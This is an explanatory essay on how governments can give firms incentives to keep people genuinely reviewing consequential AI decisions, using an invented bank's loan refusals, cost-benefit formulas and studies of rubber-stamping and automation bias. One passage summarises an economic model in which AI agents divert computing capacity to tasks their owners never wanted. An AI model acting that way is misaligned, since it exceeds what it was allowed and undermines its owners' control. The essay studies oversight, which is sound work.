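# Designing incentives for firms to keep humans in consequential decisions

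## What it means to keep a person in a decision, and why firms remove them

In human review of AI decisions, a person examines an AI system's output before it settles someone's case, or soon afterwards. This reviewer can accept, change or reject the output. Review matters most for consequential decisions, those that materially affect a person's access to work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. The deployer is the firm or agency that uses the system, and the developer that built it is often another company. Deployers pay reviewers' wages and would often prefer not to, so a government that wants reviewers to stay in consequential decisions has to persuade or compel deployers to keep them.

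Banks have used statistics to score borrowers for decades, and they now leave more of the work to software. AI tools may score a business borrower and draft the loan memo before any banker sees the request, often under bank rules that nobody has updated, according to *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), from the trade news site PYMNTS. In mortgages, AI agents (systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own) help lenders cut application times and handle routine servicing, PYMNTS reported in *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026).

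### A loan refusal, from data to letter

An applicant asks Alder Bank, an invented lender, for $12,000 to replace the van she works from. Alder's software combines her application form with her credit bureau file and a year of transactions from her checking account. A statistical model turns these into a score, an estimate of how likely she is to repay. The score falls below the bank's cut-off, so the software marks the application "refuse" and lists the factors that lowered the score most. A loan officer opens the file and confirms the refusal, and the bank sends her a letter. The refusal is a mistake because the credit bureau has mixed a stranger's unpaid debt into her file.

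An officer at Alder could have acted before the recommendation existed, either by checking the bureau's data with the applicant or by reading the application and writing down a view before seeing any score. That view would be the officer's own, but this is expensive because the bank pays for it on every application, including the many that nobody would dispute.

When the officer decides after receiving the software's recommendation, the job is shorter because the software has already assembled the file and picked out the factors that count. This is what people usually mean by a human in the loop, where a person must act before the system's output takes effect. Its weakness is that the officer reads the file already knowing the software's answer.

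On appeal, the reviewer can hear from the applicant, as neither the model nor the first officer could, and she can explain that the debt is not hers. But by then she has gone without the van for some weeks, and the bank reviews only the refusals that applicants contest. An appeal also depends on the reasons given in the refusal letter. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, that US law requires creditors to notify applicants of a refusal within set periods and to disclose the reasons and, where they used a credit score, the key factors that hurt it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stressed in 2024 that those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The applicant can spot the error and dispute it if Alder's letter lists an unpaid debt, but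 not if the letter states only that she fell short of the bank's standards.

A firm can also refuse someone before they formally apply. Under the CFPB's rules, a creditor that looks at a consumer's information and says it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy has already denied an application. A bank that has people review only formal applications will therefore miss anyone a salesperson or chatbot has already turned away.

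### Approving each case, monitoring, and reviewing in aggregate

Reviewers also differ in how many cases they see and how closely they follow each one. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which charters and supervises US national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners judge banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. (Following an executive order, the agency now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence".) The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises two of the framework's terms in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Human-in-the-loop means a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or carries it out. Human-on-the-loop means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene.

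At Alder, approval means that an officer must open and confirm every refusal before it goes out. Under monitoring, the software refuses people by itself while a supervisor watches the refusals and can hold any of them. The van owner then gets help only if something in her file prompts the supervisor to hold her refusal.

In a further arrangement, nobody reads her file. An analyst looks for patterns across a quarter's decisions, such as whether approvals have drifted, or whether the model turns down self-employed people who would have repaid as reliably as salaried ones. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this being over the loop. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight,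 where people study how the system behaves over days or weeks and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. They give fairness between groups as an example of what people have to monitor across many decisions.

These arrangements catch different errors, so one is a poor substitute for another. Only someone who read the van owner's file or heard her appeal could have saved her loan. But suppose the bureau mixes up files mainly among people with common surnames. An officer who saw one such file a month would think each was an isolated mistake, and the pattern would show only in the aggregate figures. Fixing the problem would help next quarter's applicants.

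The OCC largely leaves the choice to the bank. It writes that higher-consequence uses "may warrant" more direct human oversight, and Morrison Foerster points out that its framework sets no enforceable standards. The framework also applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. A conventional scoring model like Alder's falls under separate OCC (2026) guidance on model risk, which covers how banks validate and monitor their models. That is closer to aggregate review than to reading individual files. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI,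 and independent audits of lending models.

### Why the firm saves on review

Firms have some good reasons to let software decide alone, and doing so does not necessarily harm their customers. Applicants like quick answers, and Gaube and colleagues cite evidence that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. Better models may also help more people get credit. FinRegLab (2026) calculated that a 4% increase in lending at the cut-offs mainstream lenders are likely to use would have meant, at 2023 levels, roughly two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages.

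The bank's calculation leaves out what a wrong refusal does to the applicant. Alder pays for every minute the officer spends on a file. It has a decent reason to check approvals, because catching a bad one saves the money it would have lost. If it wrongly refuses a loan, Alder forgoes only the interest on one modest loan, while the applicant goes without the van and the work she would have done with it. Alder also never learns how an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas a bad approval shows up in its accounts as missed payments.

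Economists call a cost like this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who had no part in it. The chooser therefore has little reason to count it. The externality may be only partial, since the applicant may find another lender or complain loudly enough to embarrass the bank. But as long as some of the harm stays outside Alder's accounts, the bank will tend to pay for less review than it would if it bore the whole loss.

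The other half of the motive is moral hazard, which arises when one party can take less care because someone else bears part of the resulting loss and cannot easily see how careful the first party is. Alder is the first party in relation to its applicants and to any regulator that wants it to review properly, and the loan officer is the first party in relation to Alder.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* puts the employee's side of this into symbols. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker hands a task to an AI system with probability *d* and checks the result with effort *s*. The expected cost of checking is *d·C*<sub>v</sub>(*s*). Light checking picks up the obvious errors, and going deeper means recomputing the answer independently or consulting a specialist. If the check finds an error, the worker has to redo the task at cost *C*<sub>w</sub>, which adds an expected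 cost of

*d*(1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>)*φ*(*s*)*C*<sub>w</sub>,

where 1 − *p*<sub>a</sub> is the chance that the AI is wrong and *φ*(*s*) is the chance that a check of effort *s* reveals it. A worker who checks well thus pays twice, once for the checking and again for whatever the checking turns up. The institution wants those corrections, but the worker's reward for finding one is more work. Delegation can therefore benefit the worker while it harms the institution. Alder's managers may sincerely want careful review and still not get it, particularly if they also set a target for files per hour.

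How far this scales up is disputed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time, which is not getting cheaper. As the gap widens, it becomes in a firm's interest to deploy systems that nobody has checked, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. On this account, competition gradually leads firms to stop keeping a human in the loop.

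In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms that can pay for verification to discourage their AI agents from diverting computing capacity to tasks the owner never wanted. If every firm verifies more, AI agents do more useful work, firms compete for the labour that goes with it, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert capacity. More spending on verification alone therefore does not necessarily leave people better off, although a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can.

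Both are theoretical models, and the diverted computing power in Pinter's model is very different from a loan officer with a queue of files. The argument for intervening in lending rests more firmly on who bears the loss from a wrong refusal and who can see how carefully the officer works. Pinter's model also gives a reason not to assume that more checking is always better. When a whole industry changes its behaviour, wages and prices change too, which can offset part of a policy's benefit.

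### Four instruments, and what they have trouble seeing

Governments have four main instruments for changing the deployer's incentives. A legal duty requires the deployer to have a person examine certain decisions. Liability makes the deployer pay when a wrong decision injures someone. Through public contracts, a government can buy only from firms that meet its terms on review. A subsidy covers part of the cost of the reviewer.

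All four face the same difficulty because a signature is much easier to observe than judgment. Alder's system keeps one line for each refusal, with the officer's name, the time and the word "confirmed". That line looks the same whether the officer rang the applicant and compared her address with the one on the debt, or just pressed the key. Inspectors enforcing a duty, purchasing officers and officials paying out subsidies will all find it easiest to ask for the line, and a deployer that earns credit for such lines will produce them.

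The public wants effective review, in which a person has the time, evidence, skill and authority to reach a different result, and uses them. It may instead get token review, or rubber-stamping, in which someone gives an approval that satisfies a rule on paper but nobody examines the case. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people with no proper incentive to check AI recommendations default to accepting them, even when their own judgment would have been better.

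Strict liability avoids some of these problems. If the deployer must pay for harm regardless of how much care it took, a court needs to establish only the harm and its cause, not the officer's state of mind. But someone has to sue, and an applicant who never learns why the bank refused her probably won't.

Naming a responsible person does not solve the problem either. *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the SAFE Act, which governs the licensing of US mortgage loan officers, does not require a licence for an AI loan officer, yet regulators still look for a person to hold responsible and other laws still call for one. A person can be answerable for a decision without having looked at it. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because people are then responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. Writing about government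 agencies in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment".

### Preserving jobs and preserving judgment

Two different aims lie behind many proposals to keep humans in decisions. One is to preserve jobs, such as those of loan officers, claims handlers and recruiters. The other is to preserve judgment, so that someone who can notice a mistake looks for it before it does damage. People who hold one aim often hold the other, and the phrase "human in the loop" covers both.

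A policy can preserve jobs without preserving human judgment, or the reverse. Alder could keep all its loan officers but give each of them so many files a day that they could finish only by confirming the software's answers. The officers would keep their jobs, but the van owner would still get her letter. Judgment might well improve if Alder instead let most of its officers go and gave the rest an hour for each doubtful refusal, access to the bureau's records, and the authority to overrule the model.

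Preserving jobs and preserving human judgment require different measurements. A government can check whether the jobs survive by using headcount and hours, which are easy to get from payroll records. A subsidy paid per reviewer employed rewards firms only for keeping the jobs. To check whether human judgment survives, the government needs to know how many of the system's errors reviewers catch and how often they overturn correct answers.

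Over a longer period, protecting human judgment is harder to separate from protecting jobs. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which a firm that automates its entry-level jobs also stops producing the people who could later check the machines, because people become expert by doing routine work. For example, an officer who has never decided an ordinary application may not recognise a strange one. If that is right, a government that cares only about judgment still has a reason to protect junior jobs in which people learn to decide cases for themselves, but not jobs that consist of pressing "confirm".

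## Choosing the decisions in which human review is worth its cost

Alder Bank could have an officer review every refusal its software recommends, some of them, or none. The right choice depends on what the officer is there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely state that person's role, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person helped.

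### What the person is there for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for humans, and one person may fill several. The most familiar is correcting the system. Its output is sometimes factually wrong, like the refusal based on a stranger's debt. Other outputs suit most people but not the person being assessed. For example, a tool that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that the patient can be given a blood transfusion, which a Jehovah's Witness will refuse. An output can also fit the data well but reproduce a bias that society rejects.

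For a time, Michigan's unemployment agency let software called MIDAS accuse people of fraud without human review. The software flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer. An audit later found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the others, so the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of review.

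Other roles have less to do with accuracy. A person can give the applicant reasons, treat her with respect as a fellow human being, and bear responsibility if the bank gets it wrong. A person can also take over or stop the system when it breaks down, which Crootof and colleagues call resilience, slow it on purpose (friction), or help people use it (interface). The last two roles are the "stand-in," who is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, and the "warm body," who is there to preserve a human job.

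Each role requires something different from Alder. An officer who has to give reasons must know how the software reached its score, or the explanation will be a guess made up afterwards. Treating an applicant with respect probably takes some contact with her, and an officer who silently confirms her refusal has none. An officer can't fairly be held responsible without the power, information and time to decide differently. If a law requires only "human involvement", a bank can satisfy it with a stand-in, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of the people now in the loop are stand-ins.

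Resilience depends on keeping skills alive, though their list does not include this as a separate role. An officer who has decided no loans for three years cannot take over when the software fails. Crootof and colleagues call this loss "skill fade". Catalini and colleagues describe a related problem, the missing junior loop, in which people never acquire the skill at all. If review is meant to preserve skills, officers need to decide some applications before they see a score, because confirming the software's refusals gives them little practice.

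### Why human and machine strengths do not add up

Pairing a person with software can combine the weaknesses of both. Crootof and colleagues call the expectation that it will combine the person's understanding of context with the software's speed and consistency the MABA-MABA trap, after the lists that engineers once drew up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The lists mislead because automation changes the person's job. A loan officer who was good at interviewing borrowers now watches a stream of mostly correct refusals for the occasional bad one, and people are poor at sustaining that kind of attention. The officer can slow the software down and bring in human bias, while the software's pace leaves no time to consider context.

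In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Its captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode, which gave the crew more control but made the ship harder to steer. He didn't know that manual mode removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer steering control without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then paid to install a modified version of the system across its destroyers. A lender can make a similar mistake by showing its officers the score in large type and making the address attached to a disputed debt hard to find.

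A policymaker therefore needs to know how the officer and the software perform together, and separate studies of each may not reveal it. Suppose a developer shows that its credit model is wrong in 4% of test files, and a study at another bank shows that reviewers there catch half of a model's errors. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why nobody can simply chain these results together to predict what will happen at Alder. In symbols,

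Warr(*C*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ Warr(*C*<sub>2</sub>) ⇏ Warr(*C*<sub>2</sub> ∘ *C*<sub>1</sub>),

where Warr(*C*) means that the evidence for an inference *C* is good enough for its intended use, and *C*<sub>2</sub> ∘ *C*<sub>1</sub> is the chain that runs the first inference and then the second. Good evidence for each link does not guarantee good evidence for the chain. The studies have to match in what they examined, in whom, under what conditions, for what outcome and over what period, or somebody has to justify the difference. The reviewers at the other bank may have worked with an older model that made cruder mistakes, or had twice as long for each file. In one real case that Reynolds cites, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them. Researchers later found invented content in more than 17% of queries.

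### People with AI against AI alone

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare an answer with a known diagnosis. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, a system that queries a simulated patient's file, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. Microsoft AI announced the work in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

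These large gaps make it hard to argue that a lone doctor should diagnose such cases without help. But Microsoft compared the AI with physicians and did not test what happens when a physician reviews the AI's diagnosis, as a law on human review would require. The study also left out teams of specialists, and its simulated cases cannot show whether patients would have fared better. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with independent ones by physicians. That study would involve real patients, but it would again compare the AI with physicians rather than test their review of its diagnoses.

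Three earlier randomised trials did include physicians working with AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, collects their results:

| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2025: managing five cases; 92 physicians, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025: listing ten possible diagnoses for 302 difficult cases; 20 physicians, a version of PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
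| Goh and colleagues, 2024: diagnostic reasoning in six cases; 50 physicians, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |

In every trial, the physicians scored higher with the AI than without it, but lower than the AI alone. In the 2025 management trial, they achieved about nine-tenths of the gain they could have made by copying the AI, and the remaining difference of 0.7 points over five cases is too small to mean much. They achieved half of the possible gain in McDuff's trial and only about a ninth in the 2024 trial.

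Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were the better judges and to hurt where the AI was. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions in some cases and the patient's clinical history in others. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and overlooked how much its evidence overlapped with their own. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case to either the radiologist or the AI.

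The trials that followed the radiology experiment had results more favorable to AI assistance, but they have not overturned the pattern in the pooled results. Researchers have since moved towards testing AI alone. None of the four 2026 studies listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports a score for physicians with AI. In one of them, by a team at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel, an OpenAI o1 model gave an exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 real emergency-room cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians (Angelo 2026, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*). The evidence on AI alone is fairly recent, but the evidence on people working with AI comes from GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which are now old models.

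All of these trials differ from Alder's arrangement. The physicians consulted an AI while they worked out a case, whereas Alder's officer receives a refusal and decides whether to let it stand. The trials also used tidy written cases that already contained the facts. A loan officer's best move may be to phone the applicant, but the doctors couldn't call anyone for more information. On the other hand, a doctor in a trial knows that researchers will score the answers and doesn't have several dozen more cases waiting. The medical results are a good reason to doubt that adding a person automatically improves a decision, but a bank cannot take its figures from them.

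### The net value of reviewing a file

To judge whether review is worth its cost, a policymaker can compare the harm that reviewers prevent with the harm and expense they add. The average net value of reviewing one file is

*p·c·H* − (1 − *p*)*·r·K* − *w·t*.

Here *p* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate (the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects), and *H* is the harm from each error. The second term covers false reversals, where the reviewer overturns a correct output. This happens to a share *r* of correct outputs, at a cost *K* each time. The last term is the reviewer's hourly wage *w* multiplied by the hours *t* spent on the file.

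Suppose Alder's software recommends 100,000 refusals a year and 4% of them are wrong, meaning the applicant would have qualified on true and complete facts. A wrong refusal costs the applicant an average of $5,000 in lost work or a more expensive loan elsewhere. Officers catch half of these errors. They also overturn 1% of the correct refusals, at an average cost of $1,000 each, because some of those borrowers cannot repay. An officer spends 15 minutes on each file and costs $80 an hour. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the profit Alder loses when it turns away a good borrower. Including that profit would make review look somewhat better.

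Officers would then correct 2,000 of the 4,000 wrong refusals, which is worth $100 for each file reviewed. They would wrongly reverse 960 refusals, at $9.60 a file, and their time would cost $20. The net value is $70.40 a file, or $7.04 million a year. The result is very sensitive to the software's error rate:

| AI error rate | Harm prevented per file | False reversals per file | Wages per file | Net value per file | Net value per year |
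|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $100.00 | $9.60 | $20.00 | $70.40 | $7.04 million |
| 1.2% | $30.00 | $9.88 | $20.00 | about zero | about zero |
| 0.4% | $10.00 | $9.96 | $20.00 | about −$20 | about −$2 million |

Setting the net value to zero and solving for *p* gives the error rate above which review pays:

*p\** = (*r·K* + *w·t*) / (*c·H* + *r·K*).

For Alder this is $30 divided by $2,510, or about 1.2%. The harm *H* is in the denominator, so review is worthwhile at much lower error rates when the decision is more serious. If a wrong refusal did only $500 of harm, as it might for a small overdraft, the software would have to be wrong more than 11.5% of the time before review was worthwhile. If it did $50,000 of harm, an error rate of 0.12% would be enough. A rule that covers "all credit decisions" treats these cases the same. It would be better to start with the decisions in which a mistake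 does the most damage and is hardest to undo, and then ask how often the system makes one.

Whether review is worth its cost also depends on the catch rate. With errors at 4%, review at Alder loses money if officers catch fewer than about 15% of them. Each additional percentage point in the catch rate is worth $2 a file, so another 15 minutes of an officer's time pays for itself if it raises the rate by more than ten points and leaves false reversals unchanged. This is one reason to be wary of a rule that fixes only the number of reviewers, because a hurried review may prevent so little harm that a slower one would be better value at twice the price.

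Most of the $100 goes to applicants, so Alder could reasonably drop a review that is worth $7 million a year to everyone combined. Where the total value is negative, paying the bank to review would make things worse overall.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

At an error rate of 0.4%, Alder's software would make 400 wrong refusals a year. Officers with the same habits as before would correct 200 of them but wrongly reverse 996 correct ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 1,196. The total harm in dollars would barely change, but only because a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong reversal. If the software's errors were any rarer, the officers would do net harm even if they were unpaid. A law requiring review could therefore make sense for a mediocre system but make decisions worse once a much better one replaced it.

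People and software make different mistakes, so a reviewer who is less accurate overall can still catch some of the software's errors, but she also has to know when to leave its decisions alone. Suppose an officer gets four files in five right, and her errors are unrelated to the software's. If she always replaces the software's answer with her own, she corrects 80% of its mistakes but also overturns 20% of its correct refusals. Even when the software is wrong 4% of the time, the net value of her review is $160 − $192 − $20, a loss of $52 a file.

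The officer benefits most from evidence that the software did not have. A call to the van owner about the unpaid debt may well expose the mistake, and a similar call will seldom lead her to overturn a correct refusal. If she only rereads the credit bureau's file, she is likely to repeat the software's error, because both rely on the same bad record. The radiologists' experience with clinical histories supports this. A reviewer with new information can still improve decisions however accurate the system becomes, but errors may become too rare to justify a phone call about every file.

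Software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of files. Reynolds warns that a component copied into many workflows can repeatedly produce the same failure while no single study covers the whole chain. If several lenders use the same model and the same bureau, the van owner's next application will fail too, and the harm will exceed $5,000. This concern remains even when the software is highly accurate, but it is a reason to review decisions in aggregate rather than have an officer review every file.

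Unusual cases are a better reason for reading individual files. A system with a low average error rate can still do badly on a small group of cases, since models learn mostly from common situations. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that a system that scores nearly perfectly on multiple-choice medical questions may still do poorly when new and conflicting information appears. It also cites an evaluation of 31 language models on 100 real consultations, in which recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

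Suppose that three-quarters of Alder's 400 remaining errors fall in the 10,000 files with thin credit histories or conflicting records. The error rate among those files is 3%, and reviewing them is worth about $45 each, or $453,000 a year. Reviewing the other 90,000 would lose about $2.4 million. So careful review of a tenth of refusals may be worthwhile even when the system is very accurate. But the bank has to identify that tenth in advance, and some errors will be in files that look ordinary.

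The software's accuracy may not last, either. A recession, or a change in how the bureau records debts, could push the error rate back up to 4%. On Alder's figures, full review is worth its cost as a safeguard only if this happens in more than about one year in five. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 refusals would cost about $20,000 in officers' time. Officers who catch half the errors would find about two in a normal year and about 20 in a bad one, a large enough difference for the bank to notice that something has changed.

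The legitimacy argument for human review does not depend on the error rate. Some European lawyers consider a human decision-maker a fundamental right because, they argue, letting a machine decide someone's future reduces her to her data. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI took part in them. But participants cared far more about whether the decision-maker had gathered the data for that decision or taken it from a third party. Alder might therefore win more trust by asking applicants for their own records than by adding an officer.

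A government can still decide that people deserve a human decision even if it is no more accurate. On Alder's figures, at a 0.4% error rate, this would cost about $20 per refusal, or $2 million a year, and voters may reasonably think that worth paying. But someone should actually read each file. A human name on the letter might make a refusal seem more legitimate even if nobody had done so, and that would be worse than admitting the decision was automated.

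The right to contest a decision holds up best when the system is very accurate, because people who use that right help find the errors. The van owner, for example, knows that the debt is not hers. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the literature on human oversight focuses too much on the professional who works with the AI. Ji would also ask whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand, question and reshape it.

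Suppose 2,000 of the refused applicants appeal, and 200 of them have found real errors. The error rate is then 10% among appeals, compared with 0.4% among all refusals. If an officer spends an hour on each appeal, with the same catch and false-reversal rates as before, each review is worth $250 − $9 − $80 = $161, or $322,000 a year in total. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because an applicant who wins on appeal has already lost some weeks of work.

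Appeals also don't help people who never file one. Ji observes that disadvantaged people often have fewer trusted guides, know less about how institutions work and have less room to recover from a bad outcome. They may be the least likely to challenge a refusal, although it harms them the most. For the files most likely to contain a serious error, it is therefore safer for an officer to review the decision before the letter goes out than to wait for an appeal.

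## How human review turns into automatic approval

The case for review at Alder Bank depended on an officer spending 15 minutes on each refusal and catching half of the software's errors. That level of care is hard to keep up. An officer can read every file when she starts the job and, a year later, press "confirm" on nearly all of them without reading, even though nobody told her to stop.

### What pushes a reviewer towards "confirm"

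Reviewers come to approve automatically partly because the software is usually right. At 15 minutes a file, an officer gets through 32 refusals in an eight-hour day. If 4% of them are wrong, she meets roughly one error a day. If Alder buys a better model and the error rate falls to 0.4%, she meets one about every eight working days, and she learns from each careful check in between that it was unnecessary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this problem back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practised and alert its operator will be when it fails.

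Attention can fade quickly. In 2018 a self-driving test car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after just under 20 minutes in autonomous mode. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that this was long enough for the operator to become complacent. The car alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. A bank can't predict from one crash how long its officers will stay alert, but the case suggests that complacency doesn't always take months to develop.

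If the officers' attention faded, Alder's records would show fewer seconds per file and a falling override rate, while the software's true error rate stayed the same. The override rate is hard to interpret alone. Officers with the habits assumed earlier would change about 3% of refusals when the software is wrong 4% of the time, and about 1.2% when it is wrong 0.4% of the time. A drop from 3% to 1.2% could mean that the software has improved or that the officers have stopped checking the files.

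Quotas leave less time for each file, however alert the reviewer is. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases for the health insurer Cigna, said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on these decisions. Day kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had already reviewed, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction avoided an almost certain denial. Her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. This is one former employee's account, but it shows how a quota can make a careful reviewer look slow. At a firm with a quota, review times would probably cluster just under the target, with many very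 short reviews before each deadline.

The officer also sees the software's answer before she has formed her own. Mitchell and colleagues describe two biases that follow from this. Anchoring bias makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An officer with either bias can still spend the full 15 minutes finding reasons for a conclusion she took from the screen. Anchoring is easier to spot when the output is a number. If the software suggests a $4,000 credit limit and officers keep choosing $4,000 or $4,200 when they could choose any figure, they are probably not working out the limit themselves.

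In experiments that Spatola describes, people relied more over time on systems that gave them the answer than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

Disagreeing is also more work than agreeing. At Alder, the officer confirms a refusal with one key. To overturn it, she has to write a reason, attach evidence and get a manager's approval. Each step is sensible, because a bank should know why it is lending against its own model's advice. But if the steps take 20 minutes, an officer with a vague suspicion and a full queue will often confirm the refusal anyway. The records would then contain long, specific explanations for the few overrides and the same stock sentence, often copied from the software, for everything else. Many applicants really do fail for the same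 reason, so identical explanations do not prove that nobody read the files. They are more suspicious when the files differ in ways the stock sentence ignores.

Blame pushes in the same direction. Suppose the officer has read a file properly and thinks there is a 30% chance that the refusal is wrong. On Alder's figures, a wrong refusal does $5,000 of harm and a wrong reversal costs $1,000, so she should overturn the refusal whenever the chance of an error is above

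1,000 / (5,000 + 1,000) ≈ 17%.

Her own risks are different. If she approves the loan and the borrower defaults, the loss appears in the bank's accounts beside her name. If she confirms a wrong refusal, probably nobody at the bank will ever find out. If she expects nine times as much blame for the first mistake as for the second, she will protect herself by overturning a refusal only when she is at least 90% sure that it is wrong. Spatola adds that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it socially rational to rely on the system. Because officers leave the doubtful refusals in place, nearly every override turns out to be correct, and their caution can look like skill in the records.

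### When a better system gets less attention

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that must decide whether a person or an AI system has the final say. The AI's choices match the firm's interests more closely than the person's do, but the person can learn useful facts about the case and will do so only if the effort seems worthwhile. The firm therefore has to consider how the AI will affect the person's effort as well as how often the AI is right.

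A smaller model than theirs is enough to show how this works. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is right. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is her chance of working out the right answer herself. If she fails, the AI's answer stands. Effort costs her ½*ke*<sup>2</sup>, so each additional bit is harder than the last, and she receives a benefit *b* if the final decision is right. Her work changes the outcome only when the AI is wrong, which makes its expected benefit to her *b*(1 − *q*)*e*. Her best choice is therefore

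*e* = (*b*/*k*)(1 − *q*),

and the share of final decisions that are right is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*e* = *q* + (*b*/*k*)(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>.

If *b*/*k* is 2, the results are:

| AI alone is right | Reviewer's effort | AI and reviewer together are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.80 | 92.0% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 87.5% |
| 90% | 0.20 | 92.0% |
| 96% | 0.08 | 96.3% |

Improving the AI's accuracy from 60% to 75% makes the final decisions worse, because the reviewer's effort falls faster than the AI improves. Above 75%, the final decisions get better again, but the reviewer contributes very little. At 96%, the accuracy of Alder's software, she adds about a third of a percentage point. A lender with a good model should therefore worry more about paying for review and getting almost none than about a better model making its decisions worse.

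Athey and colleagues find that a firm that wants the person to make an effort becomes more likely to give her the final decision, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. Buying less reliable software would be a poor way to protect loan applicants, because they would suffer from every extra error the officer missed. It would be better to change the benefit *b*. Alder could reward officers for correct decisions, but it would first need a way to tell which decisions were correct.

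### What experiments with professionals have found

In an early test of the idea, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them a better AI than others. According to a summary in Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and made worse assessments. Those with the weaker AI stayed more critical and got better at working with it. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability. The data came from an international test of adult skills, according to an account quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. Such a score is hard to judge from a résumé, so the recruiters had little evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's. A loan officer who can phone the applicant may have more reason to stay involved.

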